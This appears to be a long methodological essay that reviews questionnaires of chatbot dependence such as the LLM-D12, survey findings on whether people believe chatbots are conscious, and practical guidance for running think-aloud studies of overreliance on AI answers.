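Both teams found the two factors again, and both had trouble with the "solely as a tool" item. In the Turkish sample, answers to it were almost unrelated to answers to the other relationship items, and alpha rose from 0.81 to 0.88 without it, so Coşkun Aslan and colleagues removed it. It was also the weakest item in Spain, but Tran and colleagues kept it because they considered the idea important. Both teams mention the usual difficulty with reverse wording. The item also combines three claims: that the person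 uses the chatbot solely as a tool, doesn't express feelings to it, and doesn't expect it to understand. Someone who vents to ChatGPT but doesn't think it understands has no good way to answer.

The Turkish version therefore has no reverse-worded item, and its relationship score runs from 5 to 30 rather than 6 to 36. Anyone comparing it with another version should use averages per item and leave the reverse-worded item out of the other version's average.

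The model fits the Spanish data noticeably worse. Tran and colleagues argue that the RMSEA tends to look too high in models with few degrees of freedom (roughly, few ways for the data to contradict the model), so they give more weight to the other measures of fit. This isn't very convincing, because the British model had the same 53 degrees of freedom and an RMSEA of 0.076. Sharing details of one's private life was also less closely tied to the relationship factor in Spain than in Britain, perhaps because Spanish users more often tell a chatbot private things for practical reasons. The two-part structure seems sound enough in Spanish, but I would be cautious about drawing conclusions from single relationship items.

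### Other dependence scales

Tran and colleagues describe several competitors, most of which borrow from research on addiction. Three of them are similar enough to the LLM-D12 that a researcher might have to choose between them:

| Scale | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (2025) | 8 | Seeking information, getting tasks done, and use intense enough to interfere with daily life, in a single score |
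| LLMs Dependence Scale (2025) | 18 | "Functional" and "existential" dependence, including loss of independent problem-solving and discomfort without the chatbot |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, discomfort without access, and bad effects on social life, study or work |

The choice matters because these scales would rank the same people differently. An accountant might have ChatGPT open all day and turn to it first for every decision, but have no problems at work or at home as a result. The accountant would score high on the instrumental part of the LLM-D12 and probably low on the items about bad effects in the Generative AI Dependency Scale. A student who uses a chatbot only in the evenings but has stopped seeing friends because of it might show the opposite pattern. A study of harm needs items about harm, and the LLM-D12 has hardly any because its developers did not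 want to treat all heavy use as an illness.

Tran and colleagues object that the addiction-based scales usually give each person a single severity score, so people who use a chatbot to work faster and people who use it to cope with loneliness can get similar scores. This is a good reason to prefer the LLM-D12 when studying the purpose of use. The objection applies less to the LLMs Dependence Scale, which also has two parts.

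### Does a high score mean overreliance?

Yankouskaya and colleagues define instrumental dependency as a form of "overreliance" on large language models, but their scale doesn't measure whether people accept wrong answers. The simplest way to check the scale's construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it is named after, is to go through the items and imagine who would agree with them.

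Suppose Maria and Tom each run a small business and use a chatbot for most of their decisions. Maria is anxious and consults it about everything, then checks every figure and rule against an official source. Tom likes how fast it is and never checks its answers. They fill in the instrumental part as follows.

| Item, in short | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Less confident in decisions without it | 6 | 4 |
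| Loses track of time using it | 4 | 4 |
| Finds tasks more rewarding with it | 4 | 6 |
| Turns to it even for decisions they could make alone | 5 | 6 |
| Goes to it first for help with decisions | 5 | 6 |
| Uneasy deciding without it | 5 | 3 |
| **Instrumental score** | **29** | **29** |

Suppose the chatbot gives each of them 20 answers, 8 of which are wrong. Maria accepts 1 of the wrong answers, so her overreliance rate is 1/8, or about 13%. Tom accepts all 8, so his rate is 100%. Their dependency scores are identical because none of the six items is about whether the chatbot was right or whether the user checked. The relationship items don't measure this either, since they are about company and private feelings.

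The two items about confidence and unease fit the idea of dependence as a felt need for the chatbot, and Maria scores higher than Tom on them, 11 to 7. The items about turning to the chatbot even when able to decide alone, and going to it first, describe a habit. They come closest to the other kind of overreliance, handing over a decision one meant to keep, but asking for support with a decision is different from handing it over. The remaining two items are about absorption and enjoyment, and a person could agree with both after an evening of writing poems with a chatbot for fun. Because the total score combines all of these, I would look at the separate items before describing anyone as dependent.

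Judging by its label, one of the 26 draft items was about whether the chatbot was less credible than the user. It had the weakest relation to the rest of the scale, and the researchers dropped it. The reverse wording may be the cause, since the other reverse-worded items also did badly. It may also be that how much people rely on a chatbot is fairly separate from how credible they find it, in which case no single score could cover both.

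A researcher could add questions about checking, such as how many of the last five important answers the person checked elsewhere. This would separate Maria from Tom if both answered accurately, but people forget, and many want to appear careful. A short task with planted errors is a better test of overreliance, and the questionnaire can help explain who accepted the errors.

### Comparing groups and following change

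In the Spanish sample, people who used a chatbot several times a day averaged 18.0 on instrumental dependency, against 13.5 for those who used it less than daily. *Uncovering the nexus between attitudes toward LLMs* sorted users into profiles by both instrumental and relationship dependency. People in a profile with more relationship dependency also had more depression and anxiety than people in one that used chatbots mostly for practical purposes. This doesn't tell us whether chatbots made people unhappy or unhappy people sought out chatbots.

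Such comparisons assume that the groups understand the items in the same way. *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model* (Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption among 402 German-speaking users and found that it held for men and women, so a difference between their average scores can be read as a difference in dependency. Comparing countries is riskier. British users averaged about five points more than Spanish users on the instrumental part, but the samples were recruited under different rules, and "uneasy" may be milder than its translation. Finding the same two factors in each country doesn't rule out such a difference in wording.

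To follow change, we need to know how much scores move when nothing in particular has happened. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues gave the Turkish version to 55 people twice, a week apart, and the two instrumental scores correlated at 0.70. Their item figures imply a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so the typical difference between one person's two scores is

5.6 × √(2 × (1 − 0.70)) ≈ 4.3 points

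About 95% of such differences should fall within twice that, or 8.5 points either way. A single user's score would therefore have to change by about 9 points, on a scale with a range of 30, before we could be confident that the user's dependence had changed. For the average of 100 users, the margin is less than one point. These are rough figures from a small group, but they suggest that we can use the scale to assess whether a course on checking sources made a class of students less dependent, though we can't learn much from it about any one student.

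### Cut-off scores

Yankouskaya and colleagues don't give a score above which somebody counts as dependent, and they write that it is unclear at what point support from a chatbot turns into dependency. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues likewise describe the scale as a measure of intensity that cannot diagnose an addiction.

Using the midpoint of the scale as an improvised cut-off gives implausible results. The midpoint of the instrumental part is 21, and the average British participant scored 21.2. If the scores are spread fairly evenly around the average, this rule would label about half of a sample of ordinary users as dependent. It would label far fewer in Turkey, where the average was 14.4, but that difference might have more to do with translation and recruitment than with dependence. Choosing the top 10% instead would label 10% of any sample as dependent, however well or badly its members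 were doing.

To justify a cut-off, researchers would need an independent way to identify people who are dependent or overreliant. For dependence, this might be an interview by a clinician who hasn't seen the scores, and for overreliance, a count of the wrong answers each person accepted. Researchers could then check how many of these people each possible cut-off identifies and how many others it mislabels, and repeat the check in a new sample. Even a well-chosen cut-off would misclassify many people close to it, because their scores can easily change by four points in a week. Until this has been done for the LLM-D12, claims based on it such as "30% of students are dependent on ChatGPT" will depend mainly on the chosen cut-off.

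## Asking in surveys whether a chatbot has a mind

People can treat a chatbot as company, and score high on the relationship items of the LLM-D12, while being quite sure that it feels nothing. To find out whether people think a chatbot has a mind, researchers have to ask them directly. Several teams have done this in large surveys, and their results seem to conflict. One team reported that two thirds of Americans attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT, while another reported that Americans think it unlikely that any AI system has experiences. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the teams asked and how they counted the answers.

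### Four kinds of question

The simplest format is a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you think ChatGPT is conscious?" The result is easy to report. But someone who thinks a conscious chatbot is very unlikely, though possible, can't answer accurately, and each person has to decide what "conscious" means.

A graded scale lets respondents express doubt. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, had people rate ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 100. But it is hard for researchers to decide which ratings count as a belief that ChatGPT is conscious.

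Surveys can avoid defining consciousness by asking about specific mental capacities. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate 40 capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The average was 4.60 for cognitive capacities, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones. In Colombatto and colleagues' advice experiment, ChatGPT likewise averaged higher on ten capacities related to intelligence (59 out of 100) than on ten related to experience (12).

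The high cognitive scores are weak evidence that people believe chatbots have minds. Chen and colleagues' list includes "doing computations" and "remembering things", and a pocket calculator does both in the everyday sense of the words. A respondent could give both items a 7 and still regard the chatbot as a mere machine. The emotional items are more informative, because "feeling happy" has no such everyday meaning for machines.

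Researchers also use general anthropomorphism scales. The best known is part of the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for research on robots. People rate the robot on a five-point scale between each of five pairs of words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". Only one pair, "unconscious" and "conscious", is about having a mind, and another, about whether the robot moves rigidly or elegantly, doesn't apply to a text chatbot. A user can therefore score slightly above the midpoint while denying that ChatGPT is conscious. For example, if a user gives ChatGPT 4 for being natural, humanlike and lifelike, and 1 for being conscious, the average of those four ratings is 3.25.

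### Where the figure of 67% comes from

Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States around mid-2023. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, participants read a short description of ChatGPT before rating it. They rated it on phenomenal consciousness, which means having subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. When Colombatto and colleagues used the scale again in 2024, they labeled 1 "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and 100 "clearly has conscious experiences".

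In the 2023 survey, 33% of people chose 1. The researchers counted the other 67%, whether they chose 2 or 100, as attributing at least some consciousness to ChatGPT.

The meaning of the numbers in between is also unclear. Colombatto and Fleming write that most people attributed "some possibility" of consciousness to language models, but elsewhere that they attributed "varying degrees" of it. These are different beliefs. A person who chose 20 might think there is a one-in-five chance that ChatGPT is conscious, or be certain that it is conscious but only faintly. The word "clearly" at both ends of the scale favours the first reading. Neither reading supports Live Science's summary that most people believe ChatGPT has conscious experiences just like humans.

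The result of the 2024 experiment depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 410 participants, 175 (43%) chose 1. The median was 6 and the average was 21.5.

| Lowest rating that counts as attributing consciousness | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| 2 | 57% |
| 6 | about 50% |
| 51 | probably under 25% |

The last figure is an estimate based on the published numbers. The half of the sample with the higher ratings averaged about 42, so probably fewer than half of that group chose 51 or more. Colombatto and colleagues have put the raw data online, so anyone can calculate the exact share for any cut-off. On the strictest reading of the data, a clear majority of people lean towards thinking that ChatGPT is not conscious, while on the loosest, a majority attribute consciousness to it.

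A cut-off at the very bottom of the scale can also inflate the headline share. Someone who means "almost certainly not" may well choose 2 or 3, and someone who clicks at random has a 99% chance of landing above 1. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people who failed too many of the attention checks in their advice task, which probably reduced the effect of careless answers.

Differences between surveys are therefore hard to interpret. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* surveyed 1,736 people in Poland, and 74% gave a rating above the minimum on a 1–100 scale. Poles may be more willing than Americans to believe a chatbot is conscious, or they may just be less likely to choose the end of a scale. The average and median would help distinguish these explanations.

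The fall from 67% to 57% in the United States over 13 months is larger than we would expect from chance alone in samples of this size. The added advice task, in which people saw ChatGPT supposedly give a lot of wrong answers, probably doesn't explain the fall. People who did the task before rating ChatGPT gave it higher consciousness ratings on average than people who rated it first (24 against 19), though the evidence for that difference was weak.

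The ratings seem to measure something related to experience. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to credit it with feelings such as happiness and hope, while the link with capacities such as planning was much weaker. People who used ChatGPT more often in the 2023 survey also gave higher ratings. Using it may make people more inclined to see a mind in it, or people who see a mind in it may enjoy using it more.

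### Similar numbers, opposite conclusions

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published in leading venues and 825 adults representative of the US population for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They told respondents that subjective experience is "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceiving and feeling. They then asked some respondents how likely it was that AI systems with this ability already existed.

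| | What people rated | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, Colombatto and colleagues | ChatGPT's consciousness, from 1 to 100 | 6 | 21.5 |
| US public, Dreksler and colleagues | Probability that AI has subjective experience now | 5% | 16% |
| AI researchers, Dreksler and colleagues | Probability that AI has subjective experience now | 1% | 12% |

The two samples of the public gave similar numbers a few months apart, but the researchers described them very differently. Colombatto and colleagues stressed that most people attributed some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT, while Dreksler and colleagues concluded that the public thinks it unlikely that AI has subjective experience. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees only the headlines would think the surveys disagree.

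Colombatto and Fleming contrast the public's intuitions with those of experts, who consider consciousness in language models highly unlikely. Their counting rule can make experts look credulous too. Since the median AI researcher gave a probability of 1%, at least half of them gave 1% or more. By the rule that produced the figure of 67%, at least half of AI researchers also attribute some possibility of consciousness to AI. (The experts that Colombatto and Fleming had in mind study the brain and consciousness, so they may be more sceptical.)

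The scales aren't equivalent, since a rating of 6 out of 100 isn't necessarily a probability of 6%. "AI systems" also covers more than ChatGPT. Defining the term causes problems too. Dreksler and colleagues gave visual and auditory experiences as examples of perceiving, and a respondent who knows that chatbots can process photographs might conclude that they perceive things and therefore meet the definition.

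The survey also used a question format that pushed people into answers they may not have believed. Some respondents had to name the year by which the probability of AI with subjective experience would reach 90%, and "never" was not an option. The public's median answer was 2075. But the public's median estimate of the chance that AI would *never* have subjective experience was 25%. Someone who gives that estimate can't consistently name any year for 90%, because they think the probability can't rise above 75%. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made these forecasts earlier and less reliable.

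### Have a third of people thought that their chatbot was conscious?

Another widely repeated finding is that about one in three chatbot users has thought that their chatbot might be conscious. It appears to come from Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs in more than 70 countries. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, states that a third of people "have considered that AI might be conscious" and gives the exact figure as 36.3% of 1,023 people.

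CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports on people who had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". A person who has had either experience can say yes. For example, a woman might tell a chatbot about an argument with her sister and feel understood because the reply describes her feelings so well. She could truthfully answer yes to CIP's question, but if Colombatto and Fleming asked her to rate the chatbot's consciousness, she could also truthfully choose 1, the lowest rating.

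The follow-up answers suggest that many people had something like this in mind. Agnew lists some of what gave people the impression, including that "the AI was able to give the feedback I expected", which 45 participants agreed with, and that it had selected the tasks they needed. Both describe a useful assistant. The question also covered anything people had ever felt, including passing impressions they soon dismissed. The 36.3% figure therefore doesn't show that a third of people believe AI is conscious.

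CIP also asked what would convince people that an AI was conscious. Of the respondents, 58.3% found spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity convincing, but only 36.5% said the same of statements of empathy. Yet one reason people gave for their own past impressions was that the AI had said it understood human feelings. CIP acknowledges that people's stated preferences don't reliably predict when they will attribute consciousness. As in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, researchers can learn more about what affects people by varying it than by asking them.

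The regional differences are large but hard to assess. CIP reports that 93–100% of people in Arabic-speaking regions agreed with a statement that AI is a machine and not conscious, compared with 19–22% in southern Europe. With a thousand people across 70 countries, the survey averaged fewer than 15 per country, and even a careful translation can make a statement sound more or less extreme. Chance and translation probably don't explain all of a difference this large, but they make its exact size unreliable.

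To avoid these problems, a researcher could use separate questions to ask whether people feel understood by a chatbot and whether they think it is conscious, and could separate current beliefs from past impressions. A researcher using a graded scale could also state whether the numbers mean how likely the chatbot is to be conscious or how conscious it is, and publish the full spread of answers.

### Changing the answers with a five-minute video

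If people have firm beliefs about whether chatbots have minds, a short video shouldn't change their answers much. In November 2024, Chen and colleagues tested this with 470 Americans who had little technical knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos about language models or no video, then asked everyone to rate the 40 mental capacities.

The videos were all under five minutes and had the same narrator and a similar structure. The "machine" video explained how a language model predicts the next word, and the "tool" video covered what language models are useful for and how to write good instructions. In the "companion" video, the narrator compared using a language model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you". The machine and tool videos showed the model as a labelled box, and the companion video showed it as a robot.

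People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for both emotional and cognitive capacities:

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so people weren't only repeating what they had heard. People who watched the machine video didn't rate language models' capacities lower than people who watched no video. For emotional capacities, this may be because the ratings were already close to the minimum, but the cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. Explaining next-word prediction doesn't seem to be enough to change people's minds about what a chatbot can do.

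Part of the companion effect may come from the instructions. Chen and colleagues asked people who had watched a video to base their ratings on their prior experience and "what you just learned in the video". A participant who privately doubted that language models care about anyone could have given a higher rating because they had been asked to consider the video. Demand characteristics affect all self-reports, but this is a strong form of them. Excluding the capacities that the video mentioned doesn't rule out this explanation, since someone who plays along with the idea of a caring friend will also play along with the idea that the friend has hopes.

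We also can't tell from the averages how many viewers changed their answers, or by how much. A difference of about half a point could mean that half the viewers moved up by one point, or that one viewer in ten moved up by five. The first would be a slight shift in how people use the scale, but the second would be much more worrying, because it would mean that a short video had persuaded some people that chatbots have feelings.

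### Effects on reliance

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. With each question they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot. Each participant saw four correct answers and four wrong ones, and two of each contained a contradiction. The researchers measured how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

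The companion video again raised people's ratings of mental capacities, but the videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance:

| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

This fits the earlier finding of Colombatto and colleagues that people who attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT don't take more of its advice. It adds useful evidence because Chen and colleagues changed people's ratings experimentally instead of comparing people who already differed. But the ratings changed only slightly, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on reliance. The questions were also about trivia, and nothing depended on the answers.

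The machine video did affect one kind of answer. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched this video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the whole sample. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant. This is plausible, but noticing contradictions isn't the same as avoiding overreliance, because half of the contradictory answers reached the right conclusion, and rejecting one of those is underreliance. In general, participants were not good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), although that difference could be due to chance.

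Agreement with Theta is also a rough measure of reliance here, because someone who ignored it and guessed between the two answers would still have agreed with it about half the time.

### How settled are these beliefs?

Ratings of cognitive capacities changed easily. People who had watched the companion video gave lower cognitive ratings if they answered the eight questions with Theta first (5.41) than if they rated the capacities straight after the video (5.83). The difference was similar for people who had watched the tool video (4.79 against 5.33). Seeing a chatbot contradict itself may help counteract a flattering description of it, but this analysis was exploratory and there was no clear effect across all groups combined.

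Cognitive ratings were also lower in the second experiment than in the first, which was run nine months earlier. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. However, the researchers also screened participants in the second experiment by how often they used language models instead of by how much they knew about AI, so the samples may have differed from the start.

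Other parts of the pattern were stable. Every group rated cognitive capacities far above emotional ones, and the average emotional rating was close to the bottom of the scale even after the companion video. Most people seem fairly sure that chatbots are better at thinking than at feeling, but have no fixed idea of which number expresses that view. A half-point difference between two surveys may therefore reflect what participants read, watched or did just beforehand. We also don't know how long the video's effect lasts, because Chen and colleagues measured it only within the same session.

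Watching a video also made participants more confident in their answers (4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for those who hadn't watched one), even though two of the three videos had not changed their ratings of mental capacities. So it would be risky to treat a person's confidence as a sign that they had held a belief for a long time.

### Indirect measures

All of these questions allow people to reflect before they answer, and perhaps to deny a belief that would sound silly. In *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012), Kim and Sundar distinguish mindful anthropomorphism, a considered belief that a computer is like a person, from mindless anthropomorphism, which is automatically responding to it as if it were a person without believing that it is one. Someone who thanks ChatGPT but, when asked, says that it is only software shows mindless anthropomorphism without the mindful kind.

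Kim and Sundar measured mindful anthropomorphism by asking people directly how human-like something was. To measure the mindless kind, they asked how well words such as "friendly", "likeable" and "sociable" described it. People can agree with these words without having to admit that they see the computer as human. But people also call a café or a letter from the bank "friendly", so a high score might mean that the user is responding to the chatbot as a person, or only that it writes in a friendly style.

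Researchers can also ask people to describe the chatbot in their own words, then analyse the language. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues did this in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025). They had 1,101 people talk with a chatbot that displayed either many or few human-like behaviours, such as expressing emotions or trying to build a relationship. Participants then filled in an anthropomorphism scale and wrote a description of the chatbot.

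The researchers scored the descriptions with AnthroScore, a measure that Cheng and colleagues had published the year before. A computer program hides each mention of the chatbot, and a language model estimates which pronouns would fit in the gap:

score = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

Suppose a participant writes, "The chatbot comforted me after my exam." If the model gives human pronouns a probability of 0.60 and "it" a probability of 0.15, the ratio is 4 and the score is about 1.4. For "The chatbot crashed twice", the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.50, which gives a score of about −2.3. A positive score means the sentence reads as if it were about a person.

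People who had talked with the more human-like chatbot scored higher on both measures. This is reassuring for researchers comparing chatbot designs, because the difference doesn't depend only on how people use a rating scale or only on how they write. It doesn't show whether the same individuals scored high on both measures, or whether the descriptions reveal a belief that people would deny if asked.

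People may use human-like language about a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. If a chatbot tells a user that it is excited about their holiday, the user may write that it "was excited about my holiday", which is an accurate report of the conversation. People also say that a car doesn't want to start without believing that it wants anything.

Pronouns can also mislead, because in many languages every noun takes a gendered pronoun. The Spanish word for intelligence, for example, is feminine. Agnew quotes answers from the global survey such as "She understood exactly what I meant" and "When he says he understands human feelings". Both would seem strongly anthropomorphic in English, but "she" may reflect the respondent's grammar more than their view of AI.

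To show that indirect measures detect a hidden belief, researchers would have to find people who deny that the chatbot is conscious but describe it as a person, and then see whether they also act as if they believed it was conscious. For example, they might be reluctant to delete a chatbot that begged them not to, even when nobody was watching and they had nothing to lose by deleting it. Even then, some would say they had found the begging unpleasant, as people do when a character in a film begs for their life. Researchers would have to interview them to find out whether that was the only reason for their reluctance.

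## Planning and running a think-aloud session

Researchers use think-aloud sessions to find out what goes through people's minds in the seconds between reading a chatbot's wrong answer and copying it. A questionnaire can't capture this, though it can record what people have concluded about the chatbot. The main risk is reactivity, a change in thinking or behavior caused by measuring it. Someone who has to talk while they work might check an answer they would have accepted at home, so the researcher would see less overreliance than usual. The size of this risk depends largely on what the researcher asks people to say.

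### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

Ericsson and Simon based their theory of verbal reports on short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to at any moment. They distinguished three levels of verbalization. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person only has to say it, as when someone doing a sum mutters "carry the two". At Level 2, the thought is in another form, such as an image, and the person has to find words for it. Someone looking at hotels on a map might say, "That one's too far out." At Level 3, the person has to do more than put thoughts into words, such as picking out only thoughts of a certain type or working out a reason for what they did.

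Ericsson and Simon predicted that saying words already in mind would leave performance unchanged, because it brings nothing new to the person's attention. Putting an image into words might slow people down, but their thoughts should still follow the same course. Explaining is different because people often act without having a reason in mind. To give one, they have to think of something they otherwise wouldn't have, and this can affect what they do next.

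Some of their evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In an experiment by Gagné and Smith, people who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did better on a harder puzzle afterwards. Wilder and Harvey then found that people who gave their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, which suggests that the improvement came from thinking of reasons rather than from speaking. By contrast, when Karpf had 40 people simply think aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart, they solved about as many problems as 20 people who worked silently, but took about 50% longer.

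Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the theory on a much larger scale in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), using data from nearly 3,500 participants in 94 studies. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. For a problem that half of all people solve, this corresponds to a success rate of about 48.5% for people thinking aloud and 51.5% for those working silently. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. All the methods tended to make tasks take longer.

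Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, report that the review included 47 studies of simple thinking aloud (1,995 participants) and 27 studies of explaining (875 participants). They state that explaining accounted for 24% of the variation in performance, which would mean a correlation of about 0.49. That is surprisingly large, so 0.24 may actually be the correlation, in which case explaining accounted for about 6% of the variation. Even 6% is far more than the roughly 0.1% for simple thinking aloud.

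### Evidence that thinking aloud can change performance

Even if the average effect of thinking aloud is near zero, it can improve performance on some tasks and worsen it on others. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four kinds of task. Thinking aloud raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when they chose between two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It made no significant difference to accuracy on anagrams or on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of figures. Ericsson and Simon's theory implied that thinking aloud would not affect the gambles but could affect the matrices, because people have to translate the pictures into words.

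Russo and colleagues suggest that speaking competed with the addition task for memory, and that people took more care over the gambles because someone would hear their mistakes. The second explanation is more worrying for research on overreliance, because participants may well check more sources with a researcher in the room, even if the researcher never asks a question.

Later results are also mixed. Peebles (2013) found that people interpreted line graphs less well when they thought aloud. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe an experiment in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by the equivalent of 11 IQ points but did not help younger adults. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* reports that thinking aloud had no effect on student teachers' performance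 or self-assessments, but this result comes from comparing two separate studies.

None of these experiments involved deciding whether to believe a chatbot. Sun, Li and Zhou note in *Effects of thinking aloud on cognitive effort in translation* that most of the studies in the 2011 review used problem-solving tasks such as chess, so it is unclear how well the results apply to work with texts. When people use chatbots, thinking aloud is probably still much less reactive than explaining, but researchers can't assume it has no effect.

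### The trouble with asking why

Suppose a chatbot tells Leila that a museum in Copenhagen is open on Mondays, when it is actually closed. She is about to add it to her itinerary when the researcher asks, "Why do you believe that answer?" She looks for a reason, realizes she has only the chatbot's word, and opens the museum's website. She looks careful in the recording, but she would have accepted the error if the researcher hadn't asked.

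Designers use similar interruptions on purpose to reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing functions", which withhold information or make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. In one-off decisions, these have reduced people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestions more reliably than explanations have. But three such interventions failed to reduce bias among 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

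Asking people for reasons could also make them rely on the chatbot more. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite evidence that having to give reasons can shift people's attention from the best option to the one with the best reasons. A chatbot's reply usually comes with reasons, so Leila might have repeated them and become more convinced. Since asking could raise or lower reliance, a researcher can't correct for it by assuming that true overreliance was somewhat higher than observed.

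### Choosing the task

To count the errors that people accept, a researcher needs tasks with known answers that the chatbot sometimes gets wrong. Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned tasks, while Visani Scozzi and colleagues (2026) let participants choose their own. Assigned tasks let researchers compare participants, since everyone can face the same errors. But participants may not care whether a stranger's itinerary works, and they may check it less than they would one for their own holiday.

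Participants who bring their own work know the background and have to live with the result, but the researcher has to find the chatbot's errors afterwards, and there may not be any. If time allows, it seems sensible to start with the participant's own task and then set one with planted errors, so that the planted errors don't make participants suspicious during their own work.

The errors should be plausible and not always occur in the same place. A chatbot that is wrong half the time, as in the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, produces plenty of errors to study, but a think-aloud participant who catches two early errors may check everything from then on. The researcher can instead have the chatbot answer most questions correctly and place the errors later in the session. With 12 participants and three errors each, there would still be up to 36 moments to study.

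Participants also need a realistic way to check the chatbot's answers. Liu and colleagues used a split screen, with the task on the left and the chatbot and a search engine on the right. Without a search engine or something similar, a researcher can't tell whether participants chose not to check or had no way to.

Recording people's thoughts as well as their answers is useful because people can reach the same answer in different ways. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), 201 people thought aloud, in person or online, while answering questions with a tempting wrong answer. Most of the correct answers involved reflection, but some did not, although researchers usually assume that people who answer such questions correctly have reflected. Similarly, a participant may avoid a chatbot's wrong answer because they noticed a contradiction, or because they skipped that paragraph.

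### Running the session

Participants need to know what the researchers will record and what they will have to do, but telling them that the study is about overreliance would remind them to check the chatbot's answers. A description such as "We're studying how people use chatbots for everyday tasks" is accurate and avoids this. If the researchers plant errors, an ethics committee should approve this beforehand, and participants should get a list of the errors before they leave. Researchers should not plant errors in tasks where someone might act on them and come to harm, such as working out a medicine dose.

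Next, participants need practice in thinking aloud. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) suggests a warm-up such as multiplying 24 by 36. Hertzum and Holmegaard also had people count the windows in a friend's home from memory and name 20 animals. Good think-aloud speech is usually fragmentary, such as "fourteen" or "let's see". If participants turn to the researcher and speak in tidy sentences, they have probably started explaining their thoughts instead of just voicing them, and the researcher should repeat the instructions. Adding a practice task with a chatbot would help participants get used to talking while they type and read.

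Sun and colleagues told their participants to prioritize the task if they couldn't do it and think aloud at the same time, and not to say what they thought the observer wanted to hear. Both instructions suit chatbot studies. The researcher might also ask people to read replies as they normally would. Otherwise some will read every reply aloud, and the recording will mostly contain the chatbot's words.

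During the task, the researcher should say as little as possible. If a participant has been silent for a while, allowing for time to read a long reply, a reminder such as "Please keep talking" is enough. Russo and colleagues needed a reminder only about once in every 50 problems after a two-hour training session. Ordinary comments can also influence participants. If the researcher says "good" after one answer and nothing after the next, the participant may take the silence as a hint.

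| Moment | Suitable wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | "Say whatever goes through your mind. You don't need to explain it to me." | "Tell me why you accept or reject each answer." |
| The participant goes quiet | "Please keep talking." | "Are you sure about that?" |
| The participant asks if an answer is right | "Do whatever you would do if I weren't here." | "What do you think might be wrong with it?" |
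| The participant copies an error | (Say nothing.) | "Why do you believe that answer?" |
| After all the tasks | "What do you remember thinking at this point?" | "Did you consider checking this?" |

The recording should include sound, the whole screen and the chat, with timestamps. Sun and colleagues used a program that recorded only what happened in its own window, so they didn't let participants use the internet. That was reasonable for a study of translation, but in a study of overreliance, a visit to another website may be the most important event. If participants can use their phones, the researcher needs to note when they do.

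The session should also leave plenty of time. In a study by Russo and colleagues, thinking aloud made tasks take 7% to 44% longer, and Sun and colleagues cite increases of about 25% to 30% for translation work. For a task that normally takes 20 minutes, it seems wise to allow 30. Under a tighter limit, people might skip checks they would otherwise make, and the researcher would mistake lack of time for overreliance.

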